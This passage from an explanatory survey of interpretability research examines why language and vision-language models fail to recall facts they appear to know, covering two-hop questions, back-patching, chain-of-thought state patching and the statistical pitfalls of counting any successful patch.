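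*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to recall than ranking complete answers is. The model gets only the first token of the right answer and has to produce the rest. Any first token narrows the choice, so the control uses first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally likely beforehand. If the model completes the right answer more readily than the wrong ones, the fact is stored in its weights, and its failure without the cue was most likely a failure of recall.

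## Two-step questions: a first step completed too late

A model can also fail to recall a fact about someone because it identifies the person too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Each token passes through the layers only once, in order. If the model identifies Lennon only after the early layers that recall facts about people, it may be unable to combine two facts that it can recall separately.

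Finishing the first step too late is therefore a third possible explanation for an error, alongside failing to find the evidence and failing to use it. Such an error doesn't fit neatly into either of the other two categories, because the model identifies Lennon but doesn't use that result, and so never finds his wife. "Yoko Ono" never enters the hidden states, so this is also not a case where the model represents the right answer but outputs a wrong one. The natural fix is to give the model more layers after it has identified Lennon.

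### Where the intermediate answer appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed questions that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" left out, since the model may not need to identify Lennon to answer them. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they collected 202 to 595 cases where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong.

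To find where Lennon appears, they used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, and the model then describes whatever the state encodes. At the last token of "Imagine", this recovered the performer in 41 to 78% of cases. In the five smaller models, the performer first appeared there at layers 5 to 12 on average, while the final answer first appeared at the end of the question at layers 13 to 18.

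The evidence that errors come from lateness is weaker. The performer appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones in four of the six models, by 0.2 to 3.0 layers, and slightly earlier in the other two. Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to leave the song's position earlier when the answer is wrong. In LLaMA-3-8B, information in wrong answers left at layer 7.5 on average, before the performer appeared at layer 11.9. In right answers it left at layer 10.2, after the performer appeared at layer 8.9. This is what one would expect if information moved from the song's position to the end of the question too soon. However, one of their tests, which blocked attention between the two positions, used different criteria for right and wrong answers. For right answers, a block counted only if it made the answer wrong, but for wrong answers, any change in the text counted. The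 looser criterion is easier to meet at an early layer, so it could produce some of the difference.

Patchscopes can also add information that the copied state did not contain, because the state passes through the layers of the second run, where the model can process it further. A state that encodes only the song might lead the model to write "a song by John Lennon". This matters most for a result that looks as if the model knew the answer but misreported it. In 33 to 65% of the errors, Patchscopes recovered the right final answer at the end of the question. The model may have had that answer and lost it, or it may have completed the second step only during the Patchscopes run.

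### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the timing explanation with an intervention they call back-patching. They record a hidden state at a late layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the state at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, if the model identified Lennon at layer 20, inserting the layer 20 state at layer 5 lets layers 6 to 20 process it again.

An error counted as correctable if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The table also gives the number of possible pairs.

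| Model | Layers | Possible pairs | Errors corrected, patching the end of "Imagine" | Errors corrected, patching the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

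They conclude that late layers sometimes lack the knowledge or function that the second step needs. They also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the right answers, but this means little, because one harmless pair is enough for an answer to count as preserved. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the layer-by-layer account and interprets a successful back-patch as making up for weak recall in the early layers rather than for late recall.

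Back-patching is not yet a practical fix, because someone has to know in advance which pair of layers will work. *Auto-Patching* (2025) trained a classifier to decide where to patch and reports better results on two-step questions. Biran and colleagues expect that having the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

### Patching from written reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for correct answers in the hidden states of reasoning that had gone wrong. They gave two models the 1,319 grade-school maths problems of the GSM8K test set, once asking for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and once asking for only the answer. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. They then copied the hidden state of each token in the written solution, at every other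 layer, into the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led LLaMA to the right answer, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 99.7%. LLaMA's written solution was wrong for 211 problems, and at least one patch led to the right answer for all but six of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that even failed reasoning often contains enough information to solve the problem.

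But the answer-only prompt also contains the whole problem, so a patch may just make the model start reasoning again. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote a full solution, and 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the solution worked more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and states from verbs worked more often than states from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%). We would expect the opposite if the states carried the answer. When the model usually solves a certain kind of problem, a fresh attempt at one will often succeed, whatever the failed attempt contained.

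In Qwen, patches worked best at the last layer, with a success rate of 35.3%. A state at that depth determines only the next token, and no later position attends to it. Such a patch can therefore change only the first token of the reply, after which the unmodified model solves the problem. In one published example, a last-layer patch in LLaMA replaced a wrong profit of $120,000 with the right one of $70,000. Making the model begin its reply with the token the patch produces, without applying the patch, should have the same effect.

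### One success among many attempts

Back-patching and chain-of-thought patching share a scoring rule that makes luck a serious problem. If each patch has a probability p of producing the right answer by accident, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 patches and a 2% chance each, the probability that at least one corrects the answer by accident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An experimenter would report that 87% of the errors were correctable even if none of the patched states contained anything useful. With the 496 layer pairs of a 32-layer model, an accident rate of 0.1% gives 39%, close to the result for LLaMA-2-7B. Patches at neighbouring layers have similar effects, so there are fewer independent attempts than pairs, and the accident rate would have to be higher to reach 39%. Nobody has measured the accident rate for these questions.

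The search should be compared with an equally large one that uses states that can't carry the answer, such as random vectors of the same length, on the same errors and with the same scoring rule. If the real patches correct 90% of the errors and the control corrects 87%, the real patches add very little. A second safeguard is to choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and test it on another, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did with the layers for their probes.

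Mehrafarin and colleagues tested random vectors, but only in place of patches that had already succeeded. The random vectors still produced the right answer in 20.7% of these cases, and they conclude that most of the effect comes from the content of the state. Content probably does matter, but selecting only successful patches sets the rate for the real states to 100% by construction. The control covered about 65,000 patches on 100 problems, so random vectors produced roughly 135 right answers per problem on average. If one success is enough to count a problem as recovered, random vectors would probably have recovered most of these problems too. They left out patches that had originally failed because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but the control needs to measure how often that happens.

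There may still be a real but sparse signal. In the median failed solution, 8.1% of the patches succeeded. LLaMA's solutions average about 180 tokens, so with 16 layers there are nearly 2,900 patches per problem, and 8.1% of those is more than 200 successes. That is too many to be rare accidents, but a patch that often restarts the reasoning could also produce that many.

Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, tested back-patching on questions that required shifting a weekday twice. SmolLM3-3B solved 96% of the one-step versions but only 36% of the two-step ones, where guessing gives 14%. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retested the best two. The control inserted a state from a prompt with a different answer. The table shows how many percentage points the real patches gained over the control.

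| Run | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

Because the better pair changed between runs, Serval concludes that effects of this size are not a reliable sign of where a model computes the second step. The pair 16 into 13 beat its control every time, but accuracy with that patch was 36.7% in the first run and 38.8% in the second, hardly above the model's usual 36%. Much of its lead may therefore come from the control states pushing the model towards their own, different answers. This is the same donor problem as with the yes/no questions.

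*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the results of the search to correct the model's answers. For each question, the experimenters averaged the states whose patches succeeded, subtracted half the average of those that failed, and rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Over 25 tasks, this raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. The rotation also corrected 64% of the questions that the model got wrong under both prompts.

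This is a gold-target control, because sorting the states requires the answer key. On a yes/no question, the successful states are those that made the model choose the right option, so their average may encode little more than "yes". Using one average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%, and predicting each question's direction from the answer-only prompt didn't help either. The site can clearly produce right answers, but there is no evidence yet that the model could supply the direction by itself.

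### Recognising an entity in a picture

Pictures allow a better test of timing, because an experimenter can remove the first step by naming the entity in the question. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, asked models for facts about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, using only entities that the model could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when the text named the entity and 27.6% when it had to rely on the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the gap was only 4.3 points. (*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports a much wider average gap, 84.7% against 42.1%.) When asked for the spouse or parent of the person shown, models often named the person instead, as expected if they had completed only the first step.

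Cohen and colleagues tested when an entity's identity moves out of the image tokens by replacing the states of all those tokens with states from a picture of another entity. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly named the new entity when they replaced the states before about layer 20 of 32, and the original entity when they replaced them later. Vankadaru and DuTell found that information moves from the image to the answer at the same depth in this model. The model then has about a dozen layers left to recall the fact.

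Another experiment seems to contradict the timing explanation. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a related model, Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens' states from an early layer up to layer 20. The models could still identify some entities, so the early states were enough for these. If late recognition caused the gap between text and picture, these entities should have shown a smaller gap. Their gap was slightly larger, at 18.2 and 18.3 points compared with 15.4 and 17.0 for the other entities.

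I would not count this as a refutation, for two reasons. First, accuracy was higher for the early entities in both formats, and their loss was smaller as a share of the accuracy with text (41% against 45%, and 44% against 50%). Second, the question's tokens could read the frozen states at any layer up to 20, so the models may still have recognised these entities late. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that the identity may exist early but reach the question's tokens too late to help.

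Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with the text models they were built on, or with their own answers to text. Again, they kept only pictures that the model recognised. Eleven of the 14 recalled facts less accurately from pictures than from text, though some differences were only 2 to 4 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy was 44% with text and 28% with pictures, while Gemma-3-12B's was 40% with both.

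They then trained probes to identify the pictured entity from the question's tokens. In three LLaVA models, probe accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones, much as it peaks late for documents in the middle of a long input. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, probe accuracy was high at every layer. This fits the timing explanation well, but the models also differ greatly in how much they were trained on pictures.

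Venhoff and colleagues ran a causal test on each LLaVA model, using 100 questions that the text model answered correctly and the vision-language model didn't. They recorded the outputs of the text model's early MLPs at the entity's name and inserted them into the early layers of the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions and 13% for back-patching.

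The result suggests that the later layers can use facts about the entity once something supplies them, and so that the original errors were failures of recall. It is weaker evidence that the first step was completed too late. The inserted outputs may already contain the fact ("Argentina" for an Argentine glacier), and the method chose the position that most favoured the text model's answer, which was always right in this sample. The random positions lacked that advantage. Back-patching would test lateness more directly, but this version was weak because it moved states down by only five layers in two of the models and inserted them at layers 13 to 23, after the early MLPs, in the third.

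Writing out the reasoning helped most of the vision-language models more with pictures than with text. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71% with pictures and from 68% to 72% with text. Once the model has written the entity's name, the early layers can process it as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, fell from 19% to 18%.

### A tree of checks

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested five-legged animals, provide evidence on how many errors late recognition could explain. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, they sorted errors by behaviour alone. They gave four open models 4,863 questions from the dataset by Cohen and colleagues and 2,116 about plants and animals, after removing any that a model could answer from a blank picture.

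They counted a model as recognising an entity if it said "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong names of the same type. If the model recognised the entity but answered the factual question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. They also blurred and compressed pictures until the model no longer recognised the entity. The table gives the range across models.

| Outcome | Result of the checks | Plants and animals | People, places, logos, paintings |
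|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Visual-evidence failure | Recognised only before the picture was degraded | constructed | constructed |
| Success | Recognised, right answer | up to 20.8% | up to 34.9% |
| Unrecallable fact | Recognised, right only with the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | Recognised, wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

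Late recognition could explain the unrecallable facts, which make up between a sixth and just over a third of the errors that remain after recognition. In the rest, the model fails even when the text names the entity, so timing can't be the only problem.

Even the unrecallable facts may have another cause. Confirming a name is easier than producing it, and Vo and colleagues note that a model may pass the check while representing the entity too coarsely to answer the factual question. Naming the entity would then help by giving the model an identification it lacked, rather than by saving time. They describe their labels as operational diagnostics, not causal ground truth.

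They also trained probes to predict the outcome of each check before the model answers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random scores should equal the share of positive cases. In predicting whether a recognised entity would lead to a right answer, the best probe scored 62.7, compared with 29.6 for random scores. In separating unrecallable from unknown facts, the best probe scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random scores. (A probe on the image tokens scored 33.2 on this second task, so far below random that the baseline may not match the data.) The hidden states therefore give at best a weak sign of whether a missing fact is in the model.

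Finally, they used the predictions to choose a remedy. Depending on the predicted failure, GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the entity, rewrote the question to include the name the original model had given, or supplied relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, for example from 31.0% to 63.9% for Gemma-3-12B on the questions about people, places, logos and paintings. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts, which may have included the answer. Supplying facts for every question, or choosing remedies at random, would show how much the diagnosis contributes.
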